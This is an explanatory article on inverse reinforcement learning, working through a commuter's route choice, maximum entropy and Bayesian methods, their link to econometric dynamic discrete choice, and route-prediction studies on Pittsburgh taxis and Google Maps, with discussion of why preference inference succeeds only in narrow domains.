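# Why inverse reinforcement learning works on human behaviour in narrow domains and not in general

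## What it means to infer preferences from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a method for inferring a reward function from observed sequences of decisions. A reward function is a rule that scores each action in each situation, and researchers use it to represent what a person wants. IRL appeals to roboticists because for many tasks, such as scrambling an egg, nobody knows how to write this rule by hand. Economists use a closely related method to forecast how people would react to new prices and taxes. IRL has worked on bounded tasks such as choosing a road route, but nobody has shown that it can recover a person's preferences in general. The reasons lie in the assumptions it uses to infer preferences from behaviour.

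### One driver and two roads

Suppose a woman can drive to work by two routes. The motorway takes 18 minutes and has a $2 toll. The river road takes 25 minutes and is free. Over 100 mornings she takes the motorway 80 times, and an observer who has only that record wants to know what she cares about.

If time and money are all that matter to her, and if the motorway is her considered choice, then seven minutes are worth at least $2 to her, or a little over $17 an hour. This inference from behaviour to preference rests on two assumptions that the observer has made. The observer also has to explain the other 20 mornings, when she may have missed the turn, had an errand or wanted to look at the water. The observer therefore needs a *choice model*, an assumed link from what people want to what they do, including their errors. The usual one is softmax choice, in which the probability of an action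 rises exponentially with its value.

The same commute illustrates the other terms. A *situation* (a "state" in technical papers) is everything at a given moment that bears on the driver's decision, such as where the car is, the time and the traffic ahead. An *action* is something she can do in that situation, such as taking the slip road or driving past it. The *dynamics* describe how each action changes the situation, usually as a probability p(s′|s, a) of ending up in situation s′ after action a in situation s. For example, taking the slip road at eight o'clock leads to a clear motorway on most days and to a jam on some. Her *policy*, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each situation, here 0.8 for the motorway and 0.2 for the river road. A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of situations and the actions she took in them. Each morning's drive is one demonstration, so the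 observer has 100.

The reward function r(s, a) could in principle hold a separate number for every action in every situation. Researchers often restrict it to depend on a few measured properties, the *features*. With minutes and dollars as features, one candidate for the driver is

reward = −0.40 × minutes − 1.00 × dollars

which scores the motorway at −9.20 and the river road at −10.00. The observer's job then shrinks to finding the weights. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked with a reward of this kind, a weighted sum of known features.

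A real drive has many junctions, and the driver cares about the total. The standard assumption is that she maximises the expected value of

r(s₀, a₀) + β r(s₁, a₁) + β² r(s₂, a₂) + …

where β, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they are. Adding up over time changes how one reads behaviour. The toll falls due at the entrance and the saved minutes come later, so an observer who looked only at the entrance would have to conclude that she enjoys paying tolls.

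Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that earns a high reward. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe IRL algorithms as inferring a reward function that explains an expert's demonstrations. A reward function explains the demonstrations if someone who wanted that reward, and who chose in the way the choice model assumes, would have behaved much like the expert. Other reward functions may also explain the same demonstrations.

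An observer could also skip the reward and copy her policy, doing whatever she does in each situation. This is imitation learning, and it doesn't require the observer to believe that she chooses well. The argument for inferring a reward instead is that rewards transfer better to new situations. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The 80–20 split describes only two particular roads, but the price she puts on a minute, if the observer has inferred it correctly, would still apply after she moved to another city.

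### Where the idea came from

Well before computer scientists did, control engineers asked which objectives would make a given behaviour optimal. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, started from a control law, a fixed rule for steering a machine, and looked for every performance index (in effect, every scoring rule) under which that law would be the best one. In economics, Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied Harold Zurcher, who ran bus maintenance in Madison, Wisconsin. Rust used Zurcher's record of keeping or replacing each engine to infer the costs he had in mind, including the goodwill he thought the company lost when a bus broke down. Operations researchers normally start with the objective and derive the best replacement rule, and Rust called his project the "inverse" of that. His paper became a founding work of dynamic discrete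 choice, the branch of econometrics that infers preferences from sequences of choices. In computer science, Russell posed the problem in 1998, and two years later he and Ng derived three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They wanted to teach machines skills by apprenticeship and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising, but they found that a large set of reward functions fits the same policy. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and find that they independently arrived at similar mathematics. Economists still mostly want to predict the effects of new policies, while computer scientists mostly want to train agents from demonstrations.

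### The claim about narrow domains

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want), argues that this kind of inference works in sufficiently narrow domains, such as driving from point A to point B. In these domains, people can behave approximately rationally and a simple model of their errors is approximately right. He thinks it probably cannot work for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies, because the consequences of such decisions extend beyond any simple domain.

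Christiano's conclusion about the general case is only probable, because he argues from examples and reports no failed attempt to infer a mayor's preferences from a street plan. He thinks the problem would stay wide open even with a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, so a shortage of data is not the only obstacle.

Rust expected Zurcher to choose well because he seemed to meet both conditions. Zurcher had worked in bus maintenance for more than 20 years, which is plenty of time to learn, and he presumably wanted to keep his job. Rust contrasted him with the subjects of laboratory experiments on choice, who often have too little at stake and too little time. A planner laying out a new city district is in some ways worse placed than those subjects. The stakes are high enough, but the planner may do it only once and see the results decades later, mixed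 up with the effects of everything else that happened in between.

A narrow task does not guarantee success, though, as one of the earliest attempts on human behaviour showed. *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems* (Obermayer and Muckler, 1965), a report for NASA, applied Kalman's inverse problem to people using a hand control to cancel out a displayed error. Obermayer and Muckler took mathematical descriptions that other researchers had fitted to such operators and computed which weighted sum of squared quantities each operator would have been minimising. Some of the weights were negative, which, taken literally, means that the operator wanted part of the error to grow.

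Obermayer and Muckler did not believe that, and they looked for the fault in their own assumptions. Operators might have cared about the absolute size of the error rather than its square, or responded to quantities that the fitted descriptions left out, such as how fast the error was changing. In one case they added a missing quantity to the description, gave it a moderate weight, and got an acceptable answer. They reasonably called the data inconclusive, since they generally had one subject per condition. Still, the episode suggests that narrowness helps, when it does, by making the observer's assumptions more likely to be true, though some were apparently false on this task.

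"Narrow" has another use in the same literature, and the two are easily confused. Rohin Shah, who introduced Christiano's essay when the Alignment Forum republished it, distinguishes ambitious from narrow value learning. Ambitious value learning aims to produce an explicit function that captures what humans care about, accurately enough that a system better than us at maximising it could improve the world more than we could ourselves. Narrow value learning aims to produce the behaviour we want within some domain, without expecting it to carry over to novel circumstances. Shah classes nearly all existing work on IRL as narrow, along with plain imitation. He also treats breadth as a matter of degree. A system that learns which food someone likes is very specific, while one that works out her life goals and helps her reach them is very general.

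In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano distinguishes two kinds of value learning. Ambitious value learning aims to learn a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes, fully enough that the system could go on pursuing them after her death. Narrow value learning aims to learn the subgoals and instrumental values she is acting on now, such as getting an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or having a particular bug fixed without new ones appearing. A narrow system may correct her mistakes, provided she would recognise them as mistakes.

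Shah defines narrowness mainly by the range of circumstances a system has to handle, and Christiano by the kind of aim it learns. A program that copies the commuter's steering without representing where she is going counts as narrow for Shah but fits Christiano's description poorly. Conversely, Arbital lists "remaining in effective control of the AI systems I deploy" among the instrumental goals a narrow learner might pick up, and that goal could be relevant to almost any part of life. Christiano thinks his kind of narrow learning would achieve more than it first appears and would make advanced AI considerably easier to control, though he grants that nobody understands the relationship very well.

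His claim about driving and cities concerns the task itself, which is a simpler matter. A *narrow domain* is a bounded task with a limited set of situations, actions and consequences. At the other extreme, *general preference inference* means inferring what a person wants across all of life, including in situations nobody has faced. This is close to Shah's ambitious project.

### What would count as success

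Researchers cite quite different results as evidence that IRL "works". Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes two reasons for using it, which are to learn the reward for its own sake and to learn a policy from an expert. When judging evidence about human preferences, it helps to separate three achievements, which the commuter example can illustrate.

The most modest is predicting held-out behaviour, meaning behaviour from the same setting that the observer set aside before fitting. The observer might fit a reward to 70 of her mornings, then predict the other 30. A good score is useful, but a simple tally of her past trips would also predict about 24 motorway trips, without any theory of what she wants. (A reward has more of an advantage on a large road network, because most possible trips never appear in the data, and a reward with a few weights can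 make predictions about them when a tally can't.) Matching an expert's performance is a similar achievement. Abbeel and Ng show that their algorithm produces a policy that does nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own unknown reward, but they say the algorithm may never recover that reward.

A reward that predicts behaviour under changed conditions is harder to recover. If the toll rises to $4 and she values a minute at 40 cents, the seven minutes saved on the motorway are worth only $2.80 to her, so she should mostly switch to the river road. But suppose she is indifferent to minutes and would pay $1 to avoid each of the river road's six traffic lights. Then she should mostly stay on the motorway. With a suitable allowance for error, both accounts fit the original 100 mornings equally well, and only the new toll separates them. Rawat and Rust make the general point that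 an estimated reward can reproduce the observed policy perfectly and still give wrong predictions once the dynamics change.

A forecast of this sort is called a *counterfactual prediction* because it concerns what people would do under rules or conditions that were not in the data. It does not always require a reward. If the toll had varied over the years, a tally broken down by toll might have been enough. Rawat and Rust give Denmark as a case where that is impossible, because its tax on new cars has long been among the world's highest and has varied little. Economists there estimated a model of how people own and trade cars, recovered consumers' preferences from it, and simulated lower taxes. In the simulations, cutting the purchase tax and raising the tax on petrol made Danes better off, increased total revenue from cars and reduced carbon dioxide emissions. The simulations do not test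 whether these forecasts are correct.

The hardest goal is to act better than the person does, by her own standards. If the commuter's 20 river trips were mistakes, a navigation system that has learned from her 100 mornings should send her down the motorway every time. If she wanted the river on those mornings, the same advice makes her life slightly worse. Both interpretations can predict the same trips when she drives unaided, yet they imply different advice. The choice model therefore has to distinguish behaviour that reflects her preferences from behaviour that is a mistake. Christiano calls this the main affair, since a perfectly accurate model of her driving would only reproduce it, including any mistakes.

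A system can help someone without predicting her behaviour well. Suppose a route planner has live traffic data but only one fact about a commuter, that she prefers to arrive sooner. On most mornings it might choose faster routes than she would, while predicting her own choices badly. She would have good reason to call it useful, though it would have learned almost nothing about her.

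## How a reward is fitted to observed choices

Fitting a reward usually means finding the one that makes the recorded choices most probable, so the observer has to write the choice model as a formula. Softmax choice gives the probability of action a in situation s as

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ)

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s, including whatever the person can expect to follow from it. The sum runs over every action a′ available to her, so the probabilities add up to one. σ (sigma) sets how random her choices are. As σ shrinks towards zero, she comes closer to always taking the action with the highest value, and as it grows, she comes closer to picking at random.

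Only differences in value matter here. For two actions a and b, the formula reduces to

log [π(a|s) / π(b|s)] = (Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)) / σ

The left-hand side is the *log-odds* of a over b. Log-odds of 0 mean an even split, and log-odds of 1 mean that about 73% choose a.

The commuter's two routes scored −9.20 and −10.00, a gap of 0.80. With σ = 1 she would take the motorway on 69% of mornings, while a σ of about 0.58 gives the 80% in her record. Keeping σ at 1 and raising the weights from 0.40 and 1.00 to 0.69 and 1.73 also gives 80%. The observer can infer only the ratio of the weights to σ from her behaviour, so researchers often set σ to 1. A weight then measures how strongly a feature affects choices relative to the randomness in them.

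### The price of an unpaved road

Suppose drivers choose between two otherwise similar roads, one taking 10 minutes and the other 12, and 73% take the faster one. The log-odds of choosing the faster road are log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. The roads differ by two minutes, so each extra minute lowers a road's reward by about 0.5. Fitting separate weights for minutes and dollars takes at least two well-chosen comparisons.

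Now suppose the 10-minute road is unpaved, and only 27% take it. The log-odds have fallen to about −1. The two minutes saved still contribute +1, so the lack of paving must contribute −2. At 0.5 a minute, drivers will put up with 4 extra minutes to avoid it. The fitted reward is

reward = −0.5 × minutes − 2.0 × unpaved

where "unpaved" is 1 for an unpaved road and 0 for a paved one.

The reward also predicts how drivers would choose between 10 unpaved minutes and 15 paved ones, a choice none of them has faced. The unpaved road scores −7.0 and the paved road −7.5, so the log-odds are 0.5 and about 62% should take the unpaved road. This prediction tests the reward because it could turn out wrong. The perfect fit to the first two percentages is no evidence for the reward, since two free weights could have matched almost any two percentages.

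### Choices that lead to further choices

On a real road network each action is a single turn, and its value depends on the turns that come after it. Two equations that refer to each other handle this:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′|s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ)

In the equation for Q, the value of an action is its immediate reward r(s, a) plus the average value of the situations s′ it might lead to. The dynamics p(s′|s, a) give the probabilities for that average, and the discount factor β reduces it. V(s) is the value of being in situation s before choosing an action, and the sum in its equation is over the available actions. Substituting one equation into the other gives the *soft Bellman equation*, a variant of the one Richard Bellman used for planning under uncertainty.

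In Bellman's original equation, V(s) is the value of the best action. The soft version gives a slightly higher value. At a fork where the two routes are worth −5 and −6, the original gives −5 and the soft version (with σ = 1) gives −4.69. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, shows that the difference is at most the logarithm of the number of actions, which is 0.69 for two actions.

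That small excess changes the predictions. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of three equally good paths from A to B, two of which begin with the same turn. Under the soft equation, the shared turn is worth 0.69 more than the other turn because two good paths follow it. It is therefore twice as likely, and each path gets a third of the traffic. If the observer instead applies softmax to Bellman's original values, the two turns look equally good, so the path that stands alone gets half the traffic and the other two get a quarter each. Those shares change on the return trip because the paths branch in different places.

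Ziebart and colleagues consider this a flaw in the models that use the original values. But giving each path an equal share can also mislead. If the two paths that share a turn differ only in which side of a small square they pass, drivers may well think of them as one route. In that case, it is more accurate to give each of them a quarter and the third path a half.

### Maximum entropy IRL

Ziebart and colleagues started from a result of Abbeel and Ng about rewards that are weighted sums of features, rather than from the softmax formula. Two ways of driving with the same average feature totals, such as minutes and number of unpaved roads, must have the same average reward, whatever the weights are. A model of the driver should therefore reproduce the average totals in her demonstrations.

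Many different patterns of driving have the same feature totals, so the observer needs a way to choose among them. *Maximum entropy IRL* chooses the pattern with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread across paths. Ziebart and colleagues describe it as "no more committed to any particular path than this constraint requires", where the constraint is matching the observed totals. If the outcome of every turn is certain, the result is a softmax over whole paths, so a path's probability rises exponentially with the weighted sum of its feature totals.

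The weights are Lagrange multipliers, numbers that a standard method of constrained optimisation adds to the original problem to make each total match. Researchers treat them as the reward because they multiply the features just as reward weights would. Gleave and Toyer consider this reading "(somewhat) justified" because the resulting equations look so much like Bellman's.

The method needs a correction when outcomes are uncertain. Entropy over whole paths counts the randomness of the world as well as the person's, so maximising it favours actions with unpredictable and possibly risky results. Ziebart's later version maximises *causal entropy*, which counts only the randomness in each action given what has happened so far. In 2022, Gleave and Toyer called this the most popular formulation of IRL, and researchers are still extending it. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for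 Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) defends the principle as choosing "the least biased explanation of the data", which is a reason for the observer to be cautious but no reason to think that people spread their choices in this way.

The fitting procedure is a loop:

1. Guess the reward weights. Zeros will do.
2. Work backwards from the end of the trip, using the soft Bellman equation to compute the value of every situation and action. The softmax formula turns these values into a policy.
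3. Work forwards from the starting point, computing how often someone with that policy would reach each situation and take each action. This gives the expected feature totals.
4. Subtract the expected totals from the demonstrated totals.
5. Move each weight a small step in the direction of its difference, and go back to step 2. Stop when the totals match.

Suppose 100 drivers faced each of the two choices in the road example. Together they drove 2,200 minutes and took the unpaved road 27 times. With both weights at zero, the model splits each group evenly, which gives 2,200 minutes and 50 unpaved trips. The minutes already match the observed total, so the first adjustment lowers only the weight on unpaved roads. More of the second group then takes the 12-minute road, which raises the expected total above 2,200 minutes. The next adjustment therefore lowers the weight on minutes too. The loop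 settles at −0.5 and −2.0, the values found by hand above.

The example has only one decision per trip, so steps 2 and 3 are trivial. On a network, the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the length of the trip, and these steps avoid having to list them all by passing values backwards and probabilities forwards. The computer still has to repeat both passes after every adjustment, which takes a lot of computation when there are many situations.

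### Why matching totals also maximises likelihood

A statistician would probably skip entropy and choose the weights that make the recorded choices most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. It leads to the same weights. With σ = 1, the log-probability of a single recorded choice is

(reward of the chosen road) − log Σ exp(reward of each available road)

Suppose the observer slightly raises the weight on minutes. The reward of the chosen road changes in proportion to that road's minutes. The logarithm changes in proportion to the expected minutes, which is the average over all the available roads weighted by their softmax probabilities. The slope of the log-probability is therefore the chosen minutes minus the expected minutes. Summing over every recorded choice gives the demonstrated total minus the expected total, which is the difference computed in step 4. The slope is zero at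 the peak of the likelihood, so the totals match there.

Gleave and Toyer prove the same thing for sequences of choices, where the values of intermediate situations cancel from one step to the next. The proof assumes that the outcomes in the demonstrations occur as often as the dynamics imply, which is only approximately true of a finite record. It also requires the reward to be a weighted sum of features. If the reward is a neural network, researchers can still maximise the likelihood, but the argument from entropy no longer applies. Gleave and Toyer say that maximising the likelihood still appears to work well in practice.

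### Taste shocks lead to the same formula

In dynamic discrete choice, economists assume that people do choose the best action every time, for reasons that are partly hidden from the observer. A road's total value to a driver is Q(s, a) + ε(a), where ε(a), the *taste shock*, is something she knows and the observer doesn't. She might want to stop at a bakery this morning. She takes road a over road b whenever

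ε(b) − ε(a) < Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

and the observer, who can't see the shocks, can only work out how often this will be true. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail), the answer is the softmax formula. The average value of her best option, shock included, is also the soft V(s), provided the shocks average zero. Hence a driver who never makes a mistake can satisfy the soft Bellman equation.

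Kang sets out the proof that the two models, with their scales matched, imply the same values, the same policy and the same distribution of recorded behaviour, so no record of situations and actions, however long, could distinguish them. The fitting procedures match as well. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) shows that, if the reward is a weighted sum of features, maximum causal entropy IRL and the algorithm Rust developed in the 1980s adjust the weights in the same direction at every step. *Gradients can train reward models* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025) credits Ermon and colleagues with first identifying the equivalence, in 2015.

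Economists chose the Gumbel distribution largely for convenience, and Rawat and Rust call it restrictive. The normal distribution would be a natural alternative, but it yields no simple formula and needs far more computation. To avoid repeating the backward pass, the economists Hotz and Miller in 1993 estimated the policy directly from how often people took each action, then used that estimate to approximate the values. Sanghvi and colleagues say this method gives up some correctness in the inferred reward to greatly reduce computation.

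### Error or unseen preference

The two derivations explain the randomness differently. Of every 100 drivers offered the two paved roads, 27 took the slower one. Gleave and Toyer say that the entropy term lets the model treat such choices as "random mistakes". Under dynamic discrete choice, something about the slower road was worth more to each of the 27 than the two minutes she would have saved on the faster one. As with the commuter's river trips, the two explanations lead to different advice.

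The readings also imply different values for having more options. Suppose the town has one paved 10-minute road and builds another just like it. The soft value of the trip rises by 0.69, or about 1.4 minutes. If the randomness reflects taste, this benefit is real, because a driver with two roads is more likely to have one that suits them that morning. If it reflects error, drivers gain nothing, since the trip takes 10 minutes either way. A planner deciding whether to build the second road would need to know which reading is true, but can't learn that from the traffic counts.

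Maximum entropy can also be taken literally, to mean that people like their own behaviour to be random. Rawat and Rust see no clear economic reason why anyone would. They point to Matějka and McKay, who derive softmax choice from the effort of finding out about the options. Some of the 27 drivers may not have known which road was faster or thought it worth checking. Matějka and McKay's derivation covers a single choice, and extending it to a sequence would require a model of how a driver's beliefs change as she learns.

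### Bayesian, maximum-margin and adversarial methods

Bayesian IRL keeps a softmax choice model but produces a distribution over rewards instead of a single best reward. The observer begins with a prior, which is a distribution over rewards based on how plausible each one is before seeing any data, and updates it using the observed choices. With 100 drivers in each comparison and no strong prior, the penalty for an unpaved road could plausibly be anywhere from about three to six minutes, a range missing from the single estimate of 4. As Rawat and Rust point out, Ramachandran and Amir's version applies softmax to Bellman's original values, so it treats the randomness as error. It also divides traffic unevenly in the three-path example. The method is hard to scale, and when Gleave and Toyer wrote, researchers had demonstrated it only in fairly simple settings.

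Maximum-margin methods look for a reward that makes the demonstrated behaviour score higher than every alternative by a clear margin, without assigning probabilities to choices. In a later refinement, the required margin grows with how much the alternative differs from the demonstration. The approach is reasonable for an expert who always does the same thing, but it suits the road example badly because no reward based on minutes and paving can make both the 10-minute road and the 12-minute road clear winners. Ziebart and colleagues note that real data often has this problem, either because people choose imperfectly or because the model leaves out something they care about.

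Adversarial methods train a classifier to distinguish demonstrated behaviour from a policy's output, while training the policy to produce behaviour that the classifier mistakes for the demonstrations. The observer needs only samples of behaviour, not a formula for the dynamics, which makes these methods practical for robots with many joints. But the classifier's score can mix what the person wants with how her surroundings work, and adversarial IRL separates the two only under restrictive conditions. Kang and colleagues consider adversarial methods better suited to copying behaviour than to inferring rewards.

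### What the road example took for granted

The figure of 4 minutes came from two percentages and some simple arithmetic. It also depended on these assumptions:

- Minutes and paving are the only things drivers care about that differ between the roads. If the unpaved road is also dark, the 4 minutes pay for avoiding both.
- Costs add up in a straight line. The fifteenth minute is as bad as the eleventh, and a short unpaved stretch is as bad as a long one.
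- Drivers knew about both roads, their travel times and their surfaces, and they had no third option.
- Each road delivers the travel time the observer recorded for it, and nothing after the trip matters. The fit would misread someone who tried the unpaved road once to see whether it was passable.
- Errors have no consistent direction. If drivers overestimate the damage that gravel does to their tyres, the fit records the misjudgement as a preference.
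- The remaining randomness has the softmax form. It is equally strong in both comparisons, although an unpaved road may be harder to judge, and it is independent from one road to the next and from one trip to the next.
- The percentages are close to what a much larger sample of drivers would produce.
- The trip was compulsory. A penalty of 2 for gravel and a bonus of 2 for asphalt predict the same choice of road, but they differ for someone deciding whether to stay at home.
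- Drivers want the same things in both comparisons, and will still want them when the paved road takes 15 minutes, which is longer than any trip in the data.
- All drivers share the same weights.

The forecast can be wrong even if only the last assumption is false. Suppose 27% of drivers always take the fastest road, 46% take the fastest paved road, and 27% always take the slower road because it passes their children's school. Then 73% take the faster of two paved roads, and 27% take the 10-minute road when it is unpaved, as in the data. But when the paved road takes 15 minutes, the share on the unpaved road stays at 27%, while the fitted reward predicted 62%.

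## Route choice, from Pittsburgh taxis to Google Maps

The imaginary drivers in the road example weighed two features and chose between two roads. Researchers have also fitted rewards to real drivers' routes, first to several thousand taxi trips and later to 110 million trips on Google Maps. As far as Rawat and Rust know, the Google Maps study is still the largest published real-world application of IRL. In both cases the fitted reward predicted routes better than assuming that drivers take the fastest one. It is less clear how much of this success came from learning what drivers want.

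### Pittsburgh taxis

Ziebart and colleagues developed maximum entropy IRL to model drivers' behaviour. They tracked 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh by GPS for 12 weeks, over more than 100,000 miles of driving. They matched the traces to a map of over 300,000 road segments and split the traces into about 13,000 trips. After discarding roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy, they fitted a reward to a fifth of the remaining trips and kept 7,403 for testing.

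The reward was a weighted sum of 22 features. The features were a route's miles on each type of road, in each speed band and with each number of lanes, and its number of turns of each kind. The same weights applied to all 25 drivers.

In the best-known result, the predicted route matched the driver's real route over an average of 78.8% of the trip's distance. This figure is easy to misread as the share of routes predicted correctly, but only 53.0% of the predictions matched the driver's route over at least 90% of the distance.

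The fastest-route rule scored 72.4% and 43.1% on the same two measures, so most of the 78.8% comes from taxi drivers taking reasonably quick routes, which was clear without IRL. A maximum-margin method scored 75.3% and 46.6%, and softmax applied to Bellman's original values scored 77.3% and 50.4%. Maximum entropy's lead over each of these was statistically significant but small.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) added traffic reports, the time of day and a separate cost for each road segment in a companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie*. The share of routes that matched over at least 90% of their distance rose to 61.0%, compared with 44.0% for the fastest-route rule. The extra information probably helped, but it doesn't explain the whole rise, because this time they trained on 80% of the trips instead of 20%.

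### Google Maps

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) fitted a reward to a worldwide network of 200 million road segments. They trained on 110 million trips and validated on 10 million, all from a two-week period and split by date. The average car trip was 9.7 km long and crossed about 100 segments. The features included predicted travel time, distance, surface condition, speed limit and road type.

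Their baseline was the fastest route, with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. They then counted how often the recommended route exactly matched the one the driver took. For driving worldwide, the share rose from 42.8% with the baseline to 49.6% with the fitted reward. They report this as a 15.9% improvement, which is the relative gain; the absolute gain is 6.8 percentage points.

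For two-wheelers such as mopeds and scooters, the share rose from 44.8% to 55.6%, a relative increase of 24.1%. The result comes from nine test cities, including Cairo, Manila and Syracuse, because the researchers had no worldwide data for two-wheelers. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023), the company's announcement, describes both gains as global.

An exact match is a strict test, since one turn onto a parallel street counts as a failure. A more lenient measure divides the links the two routes share by all the links in either route. On that measure, the worldwide average rose from 69.1% to 72.1%.

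Drivers disagree about routes, so no reward shared by all of them could match every route. For *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart and colleagues asked 21 students to choose among seven routes between two familiar places in six situations, such as rush hour or after snow. At most eight students chose the same route in any situation. At most two chose the route that Google Maps recommended at the time.

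The Google Maps results are evidence about predicting held-out behaviour, the most modest of the three achievements that researchers count as success. They do not show that drivers were better off with the new routes. Barnes mentions "intuitive wins" in live experiments with users, which would be relevant here, but gives no figures.

Another problem is that all the trips came from drivers who had the app's navigation switched on. They saw a recommended route, and many presumably followed it, so the fitted reward may reproduce some of Google's earlier advice. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of IRL and related methods in transport, raises this objection, noting that routes selected by a platform need not reveal the preferences of the population.

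### The receding-horizon algorithm

The repeated passes of maximum entropy IRL are slow on a network of this size. Finding the single best route is much cheaper, because Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for shortest paths, does it quickly. Barnes and colleagues combined the two in *receding horizon inverse planning* (RHIP). Its horizon, H, is the number of steps over which the model treats a driver's choices as random. For each recorded trip, the algorithm works as follows:

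1. Using the current reward, find the best route to the destination from every road segment. The total reward along that route is the segment's starting value.
2. Apply the soft Bellman equation H times, beginning with those values. A segment's value now takes account of every path over the next H steps, followed by the best route from wherever each path has led.
3. Build a policy from the result. It makes softmax choices for H steps and then follows the best route to the destination.
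4. At each segment of the driver's real route, compute which roads she would go on to use in two cases. In one, she follows the policy from that point. In the other, she first makes the turn she really made and only then follows the policy.
5. Raise the reward of the roads that she uses more when she makes her real turn first, and lower the reward of those she uses more when she follows the policy throughout. Then go on to other trips and repeat.

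Training compares the driver's real turn with the one the policy would have made, and changes the reward only where they differ.

Setting the horizon H to 0 gives a maximum-margin method, setting it to 1 gives softmax on Bellman's original values, and leaving it unlimited gives maximum entropy IRL. In the nine test cities, a horizon of 10 produced the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL. Barnes and colleagues suggest that drivers may plan this way too, weighing all the nearby options and approximating the rest of the trip.

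The evidence for that idea is thin. With the most detailed reward, RHIP matched 50.3% of car trips and maximum entropy matched 50.1%. Barnes and colleagues call RHIP's lead statistically significant for both cars (p = 0.051) and two-wheelers (p = 0.122). They consider their test conservative, but neither p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05. RHIP's speed is a better reason to use it.

Maximum entropy also had numerical problems during training, which could explain a gap this small without assuming anything about how people plan. The problems arise because the model allows routes of any length, including ones that go in circles. Suppose every junction offers two onward roads, each with a reward of −0.5. Each extra segment doubles the number of possible routes and multiplies the weight of each one by exp(−0.5), or about 0.61, so the total weight of all routes of a given length grows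 by a factor of 1.21 with every segment. The sum over all lengths is then infinite, and the model describes a driver who never arrives. With a reward of −1 per segment, the factor is 0.74 and the sum is finite.

Transport researchers have met the same difficulty in *recursive logit*, their name for softmax choice applied link by link to a road network. *Constrained Recursive Logit for Route Choice Analysis* (2025) tested the standard model on a small benchmark network based on Sioux Falls and found that it gave no reasonable likelihood in any set-up. The paper proposes restricting the set of routes in the model.

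### Tastes and map errors

The form of the reward made much more difference than the horizon did. All the fitted rewards started from the hand-tuned baseline, and the RHIP versions matched these shares of trips in the nine cities:

| Reward | Driving | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties (baseline) | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Fitted weighted sum of features | 45.5% | 49.4% |
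| Fitted neural network on the same features | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| Baseline plus a fitted adjustment for each link | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Neural network plus an adjustment for each link | 50.3% | 55.6% |

A link here is a permitted move from one road segment to the next. The worldwide version of the full model has 360 million parameters, nearly all of which are adjustments for individual links.

The weights in the weighted sum, like those in the commuter's reward, could plausibly describe tastes. For driving, the weighted sum improved on the baseline by 2.8 points. The link adjustments, which add no new weights on features, improved on the baseline by 6.5 points. That is 86% of the full model's gain, the same proportion as for two-wheelers.

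An adjustment to one link's reward doesn't show why drivers use or avoid it, because the adjustment may be correcting an error in the map data rather than measuring a preference. In Nottingham, Google's data listed a road as private property because it had a large gate, so the app sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. The gate is almost never closed and drivers were using the road anyway, so the fitted reward included a large positive adjustment for it. In Spokane, the data wrongly showed a stretch with flexible posts across it as drivable, and the adjustment there was strongly negative.

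Barnes and colleagues found such cases by looking at the largest adjustments, so the examples don't show how many of the smaller ones also correct errors. Some must reflect real attractions or annoyances that the features leave out. Rawat and Rust write that the trip data revealed how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, but Barnes and colleagues don't name the last three among their features. A link adjustment could combine the effects of all three with a mistake in the map, and the observer could not separate them.

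This hardly matters to someone who just wants directions, since correcting the map may help her as much as learning her tastes would. It matters for predictions about changed conditions. If the owner of the Nottingham road started locking the gate, Google Maps would keep sending drivers there because of the positive adjustment, until Google refitted the reward or corrected the map.

Barnes and colleagues also tested the model in a way that favours link adjustments. They split the training and test trips by date, so the test trips ran over roads that already had adjustments. An adjustment that records how popular a road is will do well on such a test, even if it is no help in predicting the use of roads that nobody has driven yet.

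The link adjustments put the right route first more often than the weighted sum of features did, but they were far worse at predicting how drivers spread themselves across routes. With the adjustments alone, the average log-probability of the car routes people took was −26.7, against −3.9 for the weighted sum, where numbers closer to zero are better. This matters for a researcher who wants to know how strongly drivers prefer one route to another, though not for an app that recommends a single route. Combining the adjustments with the neural network largely fixed the problem in the nine cities, where the figure improved to −2.9.

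### Rewards outside their own region

Barnes and colleagues divided the world into regions and fitted a separate reward in each. A region's reward was less accurate on trips elsewhere, which they attribute to local preferences. They rejected training in one small area and using the result worldwide, though this would have taken less computation. The link adjustments could not have transferred to other regions anyway, because each applies to a particular place on the map.

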